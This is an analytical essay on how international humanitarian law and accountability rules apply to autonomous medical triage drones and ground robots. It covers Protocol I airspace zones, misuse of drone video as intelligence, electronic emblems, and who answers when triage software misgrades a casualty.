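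A scout drone's work fits the definition of a medical unit more closely. *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (Gillard, 2026) quotes the medical purposes in Protocol I, which include searching for the wounded and diagnosing them. A lone drone is hardly a unit, because Gillard treats staff, along with equipment and supplies, as signs that a unit is organised for medical work. But it could be part of a medical company's equipment, like a stretcher or an ultrasound scanner. Article 33 of the Convention forbids intentionally destroying a mobile medical unit's equipment.

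Belonging to a medical unit has another advantage, because a unit that the enemy accuses of harmful acts loses its protection only after ignoring a warning, which must include a reasonable time limit where appropriate. However, an army probably can't use this status to avoid the rules on aircraft. States negotiated those rules because flying over a battlefield creates risks that a medical tent doesn't. The air-warfare manual from HPCR (2014), a Harvard research programme, also covers medical aircraft in their own section, separate from medical units and transports. A cautious army would therefore plan to meet the aircraft rules even if it classified the drone as part of a medical unit.

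A medical transport must also stay under the control of a competent authority. Gillard explains that this requirement applies throughout the transport's operation and is meant to prevent misuse. If the requirement means control over what the drone is used for, a drone that loses its radio link can still meet it. A software update that let an intelligence unit switch on surveillance would be a more serious problem, even if the link worked.

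Ground robots come under the rules for medical vehicles, which have the same protection as mobile medical units. While assigned to medical work, they can't carry ammunition or healthy soldiers. In Ukraine, ground robots mostly carry supplies, so one reserved for the wounded might stand idle most of the time. The law allows temporary assignments, so a robot could carry shells out as an ordinary military vehicle, and its unit could then assign it to medical transport for the return trip. But an enemy who had watched it deliver the shells would have little reason to believe its status had changed.

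### The remote operator

A drone's operator can have a medic's status. Article 24 of the Convention protects military personnel who work exclusively on searching for, collecting, transporting or treating the wounded, so the operator doesn't have to treat anyone to qualify. The ICRC's 1973 *Draft additional protocols*, which preceded Protocol I, counted the crews of medical transports as medical personnel. The final Protocol covers people assigned exclusively to operate or administer such transports. None of these texts requires the crew to be on board, though their drafters had little reason to think about crews who stayed on the ground.

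The hardest requirement to meet is that the work be exclusively medical. A soldier who flies a triage drone in the morning and finds targets for artillery in the afternoon doesn't meet it. Neither does someone who supervises five drones on one screen if four are looking for casualties and the fifth is watching enemy trenches. Protocol I allows temporary assignments, so a soldier could move from reconnaissance to medical work for a week, but medical work must be his only job that week.

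A military operator who loses this protection becomes a lawful target again. Gillard notes that military medics may lose it more easily than civilians, because the Convention requires them to be exclusively engaged in medical work. A civilian volunteer who breaks the rules may be attacked only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting.

The enemy may not know any of this. Greenwood warns that some detection systems can locate the pilot of a small consumer drone, who usually stands within a mile of it, and that soldiers might fire at that position, assuming he is an enemy combatant. Platform autonomy could help by letting the pilot stay farther away, or launch the drone and leave. It wouldn't change his legal status, which depends on his duties, not on how much he steers.

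### Marks, routes and the three zones

Under the Convention, a medical aircraft is protected only while it flies at heights, at times and on routes that the two sides have agreed. According to ICRC's *Medical aircraft*, the other main conditions are that the aircraft must carry its national colours, show the red cross or red crescent on its lower, upper and side surfaces, and obey any order to land.

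Protocol I made protection less dependent on the enemy's consent. Its rules vary with who controls the ground below.

| Where the drone flies | Is an agreement needed? | Protection without one | May it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over land its own side controls, outside the contact zone (Article 25) | No, though the army may notify the enemy | Full | Yes |
| Over the contact zone, or where control is unclear (Article 26) | Yes, for fully effective protection | It flies at its own risk, but the enemy must respect it once they recognise it | Only by agreement |
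| Over land the enemy controls (Article 27) | Yes | If it strays there by mistake or in an emergency, the enemy must try to order it down and allow time to comply before attacking | Only by agreement |

The contact zone is where the opposing sides' forward elements meet, especially where they are exposed to direct fire from the ground. The 30-casualty field would probably be inside it, but a road 15 km behind the front probably wouldn't be, even if FPV drones could reach it. A medical drone could then search that road without asking the enemy. This distinction may be the most useful part of the Protocol for triage drones, since attack drones now wound people far from the front.

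In the contact zone, an army has to request an agreement under Article 29, stating how many aircraft will fly, their flight plans and how to identify them. The enemy must answer as rapidly as possible, but may refuse or propose something else. Even a prompt reply could come too late for a casualty who is bleeding heavily, so agreements would have to be in place before anyone was hurt, perhaps for a particular area during certain hours each day.

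A flight plan also suits a helicopter better than a search drone, because a helicopter flies to a known place and back, while search software may change the drone's course whenever it detects somebody. The two sides could agree on an area of airspace instead of a route, and the software could be designed to keep the drone inside it. Jamming might still push the drone over the boundary. Article 27 covers navigational errors, but it requires a stray aircraft to make every effort to identify itself and explain what has happened. An autonomous drone could do that only if its designers had given it a message to send and a channel the enemy monitored.

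Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* sets out the treaty's text alongside the official positions of the United States, which hasn't joined it. Current US guidance forbids deliberate attacks on known medical aircraft doing humanitarian work, even without an agreement. But when the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the Protocol, they doubted the new rules would help much, and noted that medical aircraft "may rarely be able to claim the new protection".

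### From balloons to cameras

Medical aircraft worried lawyers long before drones existed. Cummings, in *The Juridical Status of Medical Aircraft Under the Conventional Laws of War*, recounts that writers before the First World War observed that many casualties died because nobody could find them after a battle. Some proposed lighting the ground from aircraft or balloons so that troops could find the wounded. But anyone searching from a balloon could also see the enemy's positions.

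Charles Julliot, who wrote the first book on the legal status of medical aircraft, concluded that the Geneva Convention of 1864 didn't protect them. That treaty protected ambulances only while they held wounded, and a balloon scanning a battlefield had none. He inferred from its 1906 successor that medical convoys, on land or in the air, couldn't roam in search of the wounded while observing the enemy's secrets. In 1911 the French foreign ministry declined to act on a request for a conference about medical aircraft, partly because it was hard to tell which side an aircraft in flight belonged to.

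Article 28 of Protocol I reflects the same worry. Its first paragraph forbids using medical aircraft to try to gain a military advantage or to shield military targets. A swarm that always hovered over its own side's artillery could violate this rule even if every drone in it was looking for the wounded. Under the second paragraph, medical aircraft also "shall not be used to collect or transmit intelligence data" and may not carry equipment intended for that purpose.

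A triage drone's thermal camera can find a bleeding soldier or a hidden gun crew. On a strict reading of Article 28, the drone breaks the rule as soon as its camera records anything of military value. The article makes an exception for equipment intended solely for navigation, communication or identification, but a camera for assessing wounds isn't obviously any of these. On a more lenient reading, if the army fitted the camera to find and assess casualties and uses it only for that, it is medical equipment, which medical aircraft may carry anyway. The lenient reading seems better, because Article 28 also assumes that medical aircraft may search in some places, which requires looking at the ground.

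The enemy might not accept that a triage drone is protected, though. Greenwood notes that a party could claim that even a delivery drone's navigation sensors are gathering intelligence, or that its enemy could steal the data, since small drones vary widely in how well they encrypt it.

### What happens to the video

Whether the law protects a triage drone depends largely on who sees its pictures. Gillard, who discusses only land vehicles in this context, counts gathering tactical intelligence, such as troop positions, and passing it to a party to the conflict as an act harmful to the enemy. Suppose a picture of casualty 22 shows a machine gun behind a wall. A medic who tells the stretcher team to go round the other side is using the picture for a rescue, but if he sends the gun's position to the artillery, he is helping an attack. The drone's protection is less clear if the platoon commander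 looks over the medic's shoulder at the tablet.

Engineers can reduce the problem by processing video on the drone and sending very little of it. A 20-minute flight at 30 frames a second produces 36,000 frames. A medic could review the 30 casualties from two cropped pictures of each, 60 in all, and the drone could delete the rest of the video without anyone seeing it.

A drone that made triage decisions on its own might not need to send any pictures, whereas a supervising medic needs them to check the machine's work. Supervision is good for the casualty, but it creates more material that somebody could misuse. Even a map without pictures could be misused, because 30 casualty pins show where a unit was hit and roughly how badly.

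Deleting video also makes it harder to keep the records that ATRACT's checklist requires and to investigate mistakes. An investigator might want to see a casualty the software failed to detect, who wouldn't be in any of the cropped pictures. One compromise would be to encrypt the full recording and give only the medical service the key. The protection this offered would depend on how well the medical service could resist a commander who wanted the recording.

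Article 16 forbids compelling anyone engaged in medical activities to act against medical ethics or to disclose information they believe would harm their patients. However, an army's own national law may require its medics to give it that information. The Joint Chiefs objected to parts of Article 16, partly because they thought it would give medics a new defence at courts-martial.

Software has no conscience for Article 16 to protect. An operator whose commander orders them to send him the video can refuse and explain why, but a drone will send it to anyone with the right password unless its designers have made that impossible. The designers could leave out any function for exporting video to other military systems. An officer under pressure would find that much harder to get round than a written policy.

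The United States is less committed to this rule than to others in the Protocol. According to Air University, Pentagon lawyers thought most of Article 28's second paragraph was suitable for customary law, but not the sentence about intelligence data. They regarded the ban on seeking a military advantage as customary law already. An American officer who used a medical drone's video to direct artillery would probably break that ban, whatever the status of the sentence about intelligence data.

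### Searching without permission

The last paragraph of Article 28 is a more direct obstacle. It forbids using medical aircraft to search for the wounded in contact zones and enemy-held areas unless the enemy has agreed. A triage drone's first task is to search, and the people who most need the drone are often in those areas.

An army still has a duty to look for the wounded, and the rule doesn't forbid it from searching with an ordinary reconnaissance drone, which has no medical protection to lose. An unmarked drone could find the 30 casualties, and a marked one could then fly to them with blood and tourniquets and assess them on arrival.

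Assessing someone at a known position probably isn't searching. But if casualty 9 has crawled 50 metres since the first drone saw him, the second drone may have to look for him. Its designers would have to decide how far it could search before returning for a new position. A strict limit would help preserve the drone's protected status, but the drone might miss a casualty lying just beyond that limit.

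Both sides have some reason to agree to searches, because both have wounded in the contact zone. An agreement might allow flights at fixed hours, with each side receiving the positions of its own casualties. Sending only those positions, and not video, would reduce the intelligence problem and might make the agreement easier to accept.

### An order to land

Article 30 lets the enemy order a medical aircraft to land for inspection if it is flying over enemy-held land or where control is unclear, and the aircraft must obey. Inspectors must begin without delay and must not worsen the condition of any wounded on board. If the aircraft is medical, has complied with Article 28 and has any agreement it needs, it may continue its flight. Otherwise, the enemy may seize it.

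Greenwood doubts that small consumer drones can comply with an order to land, because they have no one on board to answer the radio and most cannot relay a stranger's message to their pilot. A remote operator could comply if the enemy could contact him another way. A drone flying by itself would have to recognise the order, choose a safe place and land.

Software that obeys an order to land would be simple enough, but an open landing channel would let anybody with a transmitter ground every triage drone on the battlefield. The two sides could exchange codes when they agreed a flight plan, so that only the enemy's authorised commanders could use the channel, though those commanders could still abuse it. Pentagon lawyers would require obedience only if there was a reasonable basis to believe that the side giving the order would respect the Conventions and the Protocol's inspection rules. Before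 a fully autonomous flight, somebody would have to make that judgement and set the drone to obey or ignore orders to land.

A drone that doesn't recognize an order may appear to be refusing it. Protocol I treats a medical ship's clear refusal to obey certain commands as an act harmful to the enemy. It has no matching sentence for aircraft, but a soldier whose order to land is not followed might not wait to find out why.

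Software is harder to inspect than a helicopter. An officer can look inside a cabin and see stretchers or ammunition boxes, but he can't tell from a circuit board whether a camera has been recording his trenches. The evidence may be in encrypted memory. The Joint Chiefs wanted it understood that medical aircraft could carry encryption materials to support medical operations. Inspectors can't check the memory unless the drone's owners unlock it, and doing so may reveal where other wounded soldiers are lying.

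A casualty on board makes this more urgent. Inspectors may remove him only if the inspection requires it, but with no medic present, nobody can warn them that moving him could restart his bleeding. A label on the stretcher or a recorded message might help a little.

### Weapons on a rescue robot

Article 28 allows two kinds of weapon on a medical aircraft. One is small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded on board and not yet handed in. The other is light individual weapons that the medical personnel on board need to defend themselves and their patients.

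A drone carrying a wounded soldier could therefore carry his rifle as well. But the drone has no medical personnel on board, so the second exception doesn't seem to apply, and a gun fixed to the airframe isn't an individual weapon in any ordinary sense. A drone with a mounted gun would very probably lose its protection, even if its software fired only at attackers. If it also chose its own targets, it would be an autonomous weapon and would face all the objections to such weapons.

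The rules are slightly less strict for ground robots, because mobile medical units may have armed sentries or an escort. A soldier with a rifle could walk beside an unarmed robot without affecting its protected status. It is less clear whether an armed robot could serve as the escort. The treaties' drafters presumably had human guards in mind, and an enemy looking through a drone camera might not distinguish the armed robot from the one carrying the stretcher.

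Wanting to arm these robots is understandable when the enemy attacks rescuers anyway. In War on the Rocks' *For Humanity's Sake, Keep Red Crosses on Medevac Helicopters*, a US Army medical evacuation pilot opposes calls within the military to remove the crosses from its evacuation helicopters in order to arm them. The case for arming robots is weaker in one respect, because an empty robot puts no crew at risk. The case is stronger when the robot carries a casualty, but a gun would offer little protection against artillery or several FPV drones at once.

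### Emblems that machines can read

Soldiers on the ground can see a red cross on a helicopter, but Greenwood points out that nobody can expect them to see one on a 570-gram drone moving at speed. A painted cross is also hard to see at night, when the drone may be most useful.

Article 18 of the Protocol allows distinctive signals in addition to the emblem and, in special cases, instead of it. Annex I, printed in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* as amended with effect from March 1994, provides for light, radio and electronic identification. However, Pentagon lawyers didn't accept the references to signals as customary law, so an American army would have less law to rely on against an enemy that isn't party to the Protocol.

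Existing equipment offers a starting point. Greenwood describes small transponders that broadcast an aircraft's identity, military systems that distinguish friend from foe, and the "remote ID" standards that many countries were developing for drones. None was ready to solve the problem in Ukraine in 2022. Some countries, including the United States, also barred most drones from using the standard aircraft transponder signal, to avoid crowding the network that crewed aircraft use.

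A secure version for medical drones might work in three steps:

1. The drone broadcasts a short message with its position, the time and a claim to medical status.
2. It adds a digital signature, which only someone with the medical service's secret key can produce.
3. The enemy's equipment checks the signature against a list of public keys that the two sides have exchanged.

The time and position stop anyone from recording the message and replaying it from another aircraft. The signature prevents outsiders from forging a message, whereas anyone can copy a painted cross. But it can't stop the army that holds the key from signing messages for its attack drones. Using the emblem to gain the enemy's trust in order to kill or injure him is perfidy, which IHL prohibits. One well-publicised case could persuade soldiers to ignore every later medical signal.

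Such an emblem would be most useful when the attacker is also a machine. A soldier may have no receiver or no time to check it, but an automated air-defence system could check every target's signal before firing. Jamming could block the signal, though, and if the system were set to fire whenever it couldn't read one, the emblem would be useless where jamming is worst.

### The case for flying unmarked

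Any broadcast also reveals the drone's location, which helps if the enemy respects medical aircraft but is dangerous if the enemy targets them, as Ukrainian medics say Russian forces target evacuation teams.

In an invented example, the enemy notices an unmarked drone on 30 per cent of flights and always shoots it down. Marking it with a signal raises the chance of being noticed to 50 per cent, but a share *r* of the soldiers who notice it hold their fire. The chance of losing the marked drone is then 50% × (1 − *r*), which is below 30 per cent only if *r* is more than 40 per cent. Losses rise to 45 per cent of flights if one soldier in ten holds his fire, and fall to 10 per cent if eight in ten do. An army could estimate real figures by comparing losses of marked and unmarked drones in the same sector.

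Flying unmarked weakens a triage drone's legal protection. Under US guidance, the emblem helps people identify protected objects but doesn't create their protection, so they remain protected without it. Under Protocol I, parties need only "endeavour" to make medical transports identifiable. But Article 36 of the Convention calls for marks on medical aircraft, and in the contact zone the enemy's duty to respect an aircraft begins only when they recognise it as medical. A soldier who shoots down an unmarked drone, honestly believing it is a scout, has probably broken no rule.

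If many armies fly medical drones without an emblem, soldiers who would have spared them could not tell which drones to spare, and might become quicker to shoot at all of them. An electronic emblem has an advantage over paint because the army can switch it off in a sector where the enemy attacks medics and leave it on elsewhere. If the drone also logged each broadcast, the log could help show that whoever shot it down had been told it was a medical drone.

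## Who answers when a triage drone is wrong

A log of a drone's broadcasts can help show who is to blame for shooting it down. It is harder to say who is responsible when a casualty dies because the drone's software misjudged them.

Take casualty 14 on the 30-casualty field. A metal fragment has gone in under the edge of his body armour, and he is bleeding inside the abdomen. The camera shows no blood, the sensors read a pulse of 96, and he answers the loudspeaker. The software grades him "delayed". He needed a surgeon within the hour, and he dies after two. His death could happen in three ways:

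- **Approval:** the medic read the drone's report and confirmed the grade.
- **Watching:** the machine acted on its own grades while the medic watched all 30 cases, and he didn't intervene.
- **Lost link:** a vehicle with one free place was heading for casualty 14, who was nearest, when jamming cut the medic off. The drone turned it round to collect casualty 9, who lived.

The table shows what an investigator would ask about each party.

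| Party | Approval | Watching | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | Did anything in the report give him reason to doubt the grade? | Could he have reached this case in time? | Did he help to set the drone's orders? |
| Commander | Did he leave the medic enough time to check? | Why did one medic have 30 cases? | Did he allow the drone to redirect vehicles by itself? |
| Developer | Did the screen show which readings were poor or missing? | Did the software bring doubtful cases to the top? | Did the software follow its orders? |
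| Procuring authority | Had it tested the software on internal bleeding? | Had it tested medics with this workload? | Had it tested the drone under jamming? |
| State | Was the standard of care reasonable? | Had it provided enough medics? | Was there a better way to reach him? |

The less control the medic has, the more the important questions are about choices other people made weeks or months earlier. Each legal route treats those choices differently.

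### Military and professional discipline

If a medic is held responsible, it will most likely be through military discipline. A British soldier who performs a duty negligently commits an offence under the Armed Forces Act 2006, and American military law punishes dereliction of duty, including when it results from neglect. Doctors, nurses and paramedics may also have to answer to the civilian bodies that license them.

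In the approval case, a charge against the medic would be plausible if he confirmed the grade without opening a report that showed casualty 14 becoming less alert. The charge would be weak if he read the report and everything in it looked normal. In the watching case, a prosecutor would have to show that a careful medic would have got to casualty 14 in time, which is hard if the machine grades people faster than anyone can review them. In the lost-link case, the medic did nothing wrong unless he helped write bad orders.

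A commander can also be negligent, for instance by giving one medic 30 cases when the drone was approved for at most ten per medic. Civilian engineers are usually outside military discipline, so their punishment is more likely to be a lost job or a cancelled contract.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services, Longo (2026) recommends reviews that separate failures of competence, culpable violations and reasonable mistakes. That seems right for all three cases, because more training might help a medic who misread the drone's report but not one who had no time to open it.

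### Why an honest error is not a war crime

The gravest crimes against the wounded require more than a mistake. The First Geneva Convention lists "wilful killing" and "wilfully causing great suffering" among its grave breaches. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. A medic who believed that casualty 14 could wait didn't intend his death, and neither did the engineer who wrote the software.

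The answer changes if someone knew the triage grade was wrong. A medic who realised that casualty 14 was bleeding internally, and left him to die because he was an enemy, could be guilty of a war crime. An officer who had the software grade enemy soldiers as less urgent than they were, knowing that some would die, could also be guilty, because the software would be carrying out the officer's decision.

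Ordinary criminal law has a lower threshold. English law, which applies to British service personnel abroad, includes manslaughter by gross negligence, which requires a serious and obvious risk of death and a failure bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. One mistaken tap would rarely qualify. A manager who knew that a pulse reader gave normal readings for people in shock, and hid this from the army, would face a much greater legal risk. Prosecuting the Ministry of Defence would be difficult, because the law on corporate manslaughter exempts military operations and preparations for them.

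### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit, if he fails to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A medic's honest mistake isn't a crime, and a drone can't commit one.

A commander's liability also depends on what he knew. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about cyber weapons, cites the Blaškić case at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, where the appeal judges rejected a negligence standard and held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" wasn't enough. The Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders, since it also covers those who "should have known". Even so, a commander who has read that the software misses 15 per cent of urgent casualties knows about a risk of error, which is different from knowing that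 his subordinates are about to commit crimes.

Malik and colleagues also point out that a commander authorises an autonomous system well before it acts, so he can deny knowing what it then did. This excuse is weaker in a disciplinary hearing, where he can be asked to justify the authorisation itself.

### State responsibility

The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. Malik and colleagues explain that the conduct of a state organ counts as the state's own under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. An army is a state organ, so turning the vehicle round counts as the state's act whether a medic or a drone did it.

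But a claimant must still show that the state broke a rule. Neither Article 12 nor Article 15 of the Convention guarantees correct triage. If the army used reasonable care and the drone was better than the alternatives, the state may not have breached any rule when casualty 14 died. A claim would be stronger if the army had never tested the drone on internal bleeding.

If casualty 14 is a prisoner, his government can bring a claim against the state that held him, but if he is one of the army's own soldiers, no foreign government has much reason to complain. In Britain, human rights law partly fills this gap. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the European Convention on Human Rights can protect British soldiers serving abroad. The convention's right to life can oblige a state to investigate a death.

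### Civil claims, combat immunity and Feres

Casualty 14's family might sue for negligence. In Britain they would face combat immunity, a doctrine that keeps courts from judging decisions made during combat. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a soldier owed no duty of care to a comrade while they were firing on the enemy. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court interpreted the doctrine narrowly and let families pursue claims about equipment and training that the ministry had arranged away from the fighting.

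A medic who taps a screen under fire is therefore probably protected from claims, but the decision to buy a drone that nobody had tested on internal bleeding may not be. This makes claims more likely to fall on the procuring authority, which had more time to consider its decision, than on the medic.

American law draws no such line. In *Feres v United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government for injuries "incident to service". One of the claims it rejected came from a soldier whose army surgeon had left a towel in his abdomen. A 2019 law created an administrative process for malpractice claims, but it covers care in military hospitals and clinics, not on a battlefield. The family could sue the developer instead, but in *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988) the Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence if the government approved reasonably precise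 specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

Causation is another obstacle. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused damages to a patient whose chance of survival was already below 50 per cent before a late cancer diagnosis reduced it. Suppose casualty 14 had a 45 per cent chance of survival with prompt surgery and none without it. His family would lose, because he would probably have died even with surgery. If 100 casualties lost the same chance, about 45 would die who would have lived with surgery, and none of the families could prove its case.

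### Which rules cover a machine that isn't a weapon

Much regulation of military autonomy concerns weapons. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) notes that Article 36 reviews focus on the use of force, although robots also support and advise people. The main American directive on autonomy, 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, also focuses on force. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the directive's standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A triage drone uses no force, so the directive doesn't cover it unless the drone is also armed. The five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover both combat and non-combat work, but they don't specify who should approve a triage rule.

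Britain's policy is broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI, and its examples include software that supports decisions and allocates tasks. It says an AI system's behaviour "is not solely the responsibility of the operator". The people in charge must identify who is responsible at each stage, including for the training data. They must also state who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use and how people exercise control over it.

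Riskier systems need approval from more senior people. Officials rate the ethical risk that remains after taking the safeguards into account. If they rate it "severe" or "critical", the decision goes to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. When a system moves from development into use, the receiving organisation's senior officer for responsible AI must understand and accept the risk. UK Defence Journal reports that every major part of the ministry has now appointed such an officer.

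For casualty 14, this policy should identify people besides the medic who are accountable. But its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It is also internal policy, so a breach could support a disciplinary charge or serve as evidence of negligence, but it doesn't by itself give the family a right to sue.

Longo notes that the EU's AI Act classes emergency patient triage as high-risk, which brings a requirement for human oversight. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act doesn't cover a drone that only an army uses. It could cover the same model if an ambulance service used it after a train crash. A developer that sells to both would have to prepare evidence for the civilian version anyway, and an army could ask for a copy.

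### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think better rules can't solve the whole problem. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the manual, which explains how the machine will behave. If a machine keeps learning after delivery, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be blamed.

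In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. A medic who has lost his link is in much the same position.

Another example, closer to triage, is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Matthias argues that having an expert check every diagnosis is no remedy, because nobody would need the program if there were enough experts to do that. Armies want triage drones because they, too, have too few experts.

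In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the paper on naval rescue, extended the argument to autonomous weapons. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a war crime that such a weapon chose to commit, and meaningless to punish the machine. Since just war requires someone to answer for killing, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

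Sparrow's conclusion is hard to apply to triage, because an army that gives up its triage drone may leave casualties waiting even longer for help. Matthias's argument applies more easily, because it covers any harm caused by a machine whose behavior nobody can predict.

However, an army can avoid much of the unpredictability by freezing the software before deployment and retesting each new version. Testers could then predict how often the drone would misjudge casualties, though not which ones. On 200 battlefields with six urgent casualties each, software that misses 15 per cent of them would miss about 180 people (200 × 6 × 0.15). Whoever approves the drone accepts roughly that number and can fairly be asked to justify it. This argument fails if nobody has measured the error rate for hidden bleeding, or if battle conditions differ greatly from the tests.

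Another reply is that there are several responsibility gaps, some easier to close than others. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four, which Longo summarises. There may be nobody to blame for casualty 14's death, nobody who can explain it, no public body that accounts for it to citizens, or nobody who was able and motivated to prevent it. An army could close the last three by keeping good records, publishing its findings and giving someone the job of looking for dangerous errors, even if no one deserves punishment for this death.

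*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) surveys other proposals, including forward-looking responsibility, which focuses on correcting the fault, and vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for what another did. It claims to prove that accountability is impossible, not merely difficult, under formally specified conditions. Such a proof applies only to systems that meet those conditions, and an army may be able to avoid building one that does. Malik and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's idea of "war torts", which would hold the state responsible for harm from autonomous weapons without finding an individual culprit. Something similar seems well suited to triage, where a death can call for accountability even if nobody committed a crime.

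### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may be too quick to blame someone when a triage drone is wrong. When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, because blaming them protects the machine's reputation much as the crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

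Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, a newspaper headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that blaming them leaves out the designers, the managers who ignored a recurring fault, and the regulators.

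The medic in the approval case could end up in the same position. His name is beside the grade, and the log shows that he confirmed it. But he saw the same pictures as the software, and they showed no blood. Longo cites a study in which drone-based pulse readings had an overall error of 14.3 beats a minute and a third of the recordings failed. With an error of that size, casualty 14's true pulse could have been 110 when the drone read 96. If the screen showed only "delayed" and a single confidence score, the medic could not have known this.

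Longo also reports four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. In the approval case, the medic could change the grade but lacked the information he needed to know that he should. In the watching case, he could change the grades only of casualties he could get to. When the link was down, he had neither the power nor the information. His intentions were good throughout, but exhaustion may have weakened his self-control. A medic in the loop can therefore be accountable in name only, and the evidence on automation bias and review time suggests this would be common.

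A medic who had a quiet minute, a clear warning on the screen and a free place on the vehicle should still have to explain why he approved the grade. But a commander who gave one medic 30 cases might find it convenient to blame the software. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on responsibility in military teams of humans and AI, cites the habit of blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. The others are the number of people involved, the acceptance of bugs as inevitable, and companies owning software without being liable for it.

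### What a decision log should record

ATRACT's checklist asks developers to settle in advance who answers for errors, but an investigator also needs to know what happened. Longo warns that a log may record that an operator approved a category without recording how uncertain it was. For casualty 14, a fair log would need at least:

- the readings, including those that failed or were missing
- the software version and its confidence in the grade
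- exactly what the medic's screen showed, and for how long he had the report open
- how many other cases were waiting
- the state of the link, and any order the drone sent to a vehicle

The number of waiting cases matters because the other entries can mislead without it. A medic who approved a grade after four seconds looks careless unless 12 other reports were open at the time.

Investigators won't always be able to tell from a log why the software graded a casualty "delayed". The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that explaining an individual decision in terms people understand can be difficult or impossible. Investigators could still run the recorded readings through the same software, then alter them to see which changes would have produced a different grade.

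Logs may also change how medics behave. If an army uses them mainly to find someone to blame, a sensible medic will keep each report open long enough to look careful, even when a casualty needs him elsewhere. The army could reduce this pressure by protecting medics who report honest mistakes, as civil aviation often does for pilots, while still punishing those who falsify records.

### Naming who approved the limits

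A log is more useful if somebody has approved limits to compare it with. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), by Michael Carey, proposes this for armed drones. He argues that approval of every attack has become unworkable in Ukraine, where jamming cuts links and operators have too little time. Someone who approves machine-chosen targets in seconds is often "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". Carey would therefore attach responsibility to decisions that commanders can still make carefully:

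1. Testers certify how well each drone can carry out each program, meaning its permitted targets, rules and level of autonomy.
2. The commander selects a program and divides the battlefield into cells. Each cell has a risk rating, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time.
3. The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio link.
4. When the time runs out, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode.

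After a mistake, investigators can ask whether the commander rated the cell correctly, whether the drone should have been certified, and whether the level of autonomy was appropriate. These questions have answers even when nobody approved the individual attack.

Much of this would work for triage. A commander could let drones search, talk to casualties and drop tourniquets by themselves until 15:00 on the 30-casualty field, but not let them redirect vehicles. If a drone then turned the vehicle away from casualty 14, the developer would have to explain why it broke its limits. If the commander had allowed redirection, he would have to explain that choice. JSP 936 already requires measures to constrain a system's behaviour, and says these may limit where and when it operates or which functions it can use.

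But the Lieber Institute proposal needs three changes, one of them to the fail-safe. An armed drone in its most restrictive mode holds its fire, which is usually the safe choice for civilians. A triage drone has no equally safe way to stop, so its fallback should keep it searching, monitoring and giving first aid.

The map is also less useful for judging the risk of triage than the risk of an attack. An attack is more dangerous to civilians near a hospital than in an empty field, but internal bleeding is just as hard to see in either place. A triage certificate would need separate error rates for different injuries and conditions, because software that is 85 per cent accurate overall could still miss most abdominal bleeding.

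A senior medical officer, rather than a commander, should approve the medical rule, including the ranking method and the miss rate. The commander can judge the roads, the jamming and the danger to vehicles. If both sign, each could blame the other, so the form would have to state who decided what.

The proposal also assumes that people have no time to approve each decision, but evacuations in Ukraine often allow time for this. When there is time, a medic should review each grade even if the drone is working within approved limits, because those limits don't provide a second check on casualty 14's grade.

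### Judging the rule for a lost link

The answer in the lost-link case depends on whether the orders let the drone redirect the vehicle. Suppose redirecting gives the free place to the more urgent casualty eight times in ten. In ten such cases, forbidding it would protect two people like casualty 14, but eight people like casualty 9 would lose their places.

The officer who allowed redirection may therefore have made the right choice even though casualty 14 died. An inquiry that looked only at the death would probably condemn the rule, and the next officer would forbid redirection to protect himself. A fairer inquiry would judge the rule on what the officer knew when he approved it, including how well the drone had performed in tests with the link cut. He would have a poor defence if there had been no tests, or if he had copied the orders from a mission with more vehicles and better roads.

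### Paying without finding fault

Compensation can be paid before these arguments are settled. Britain's Armed Forces Compensation Scheme covers injuries and deaths caused by service without requiring proof of negligence. If casualty 14 was a British soldier, his family could claim under it in all three cases. A villager or prisoner graded by the same drone has no such scheme.

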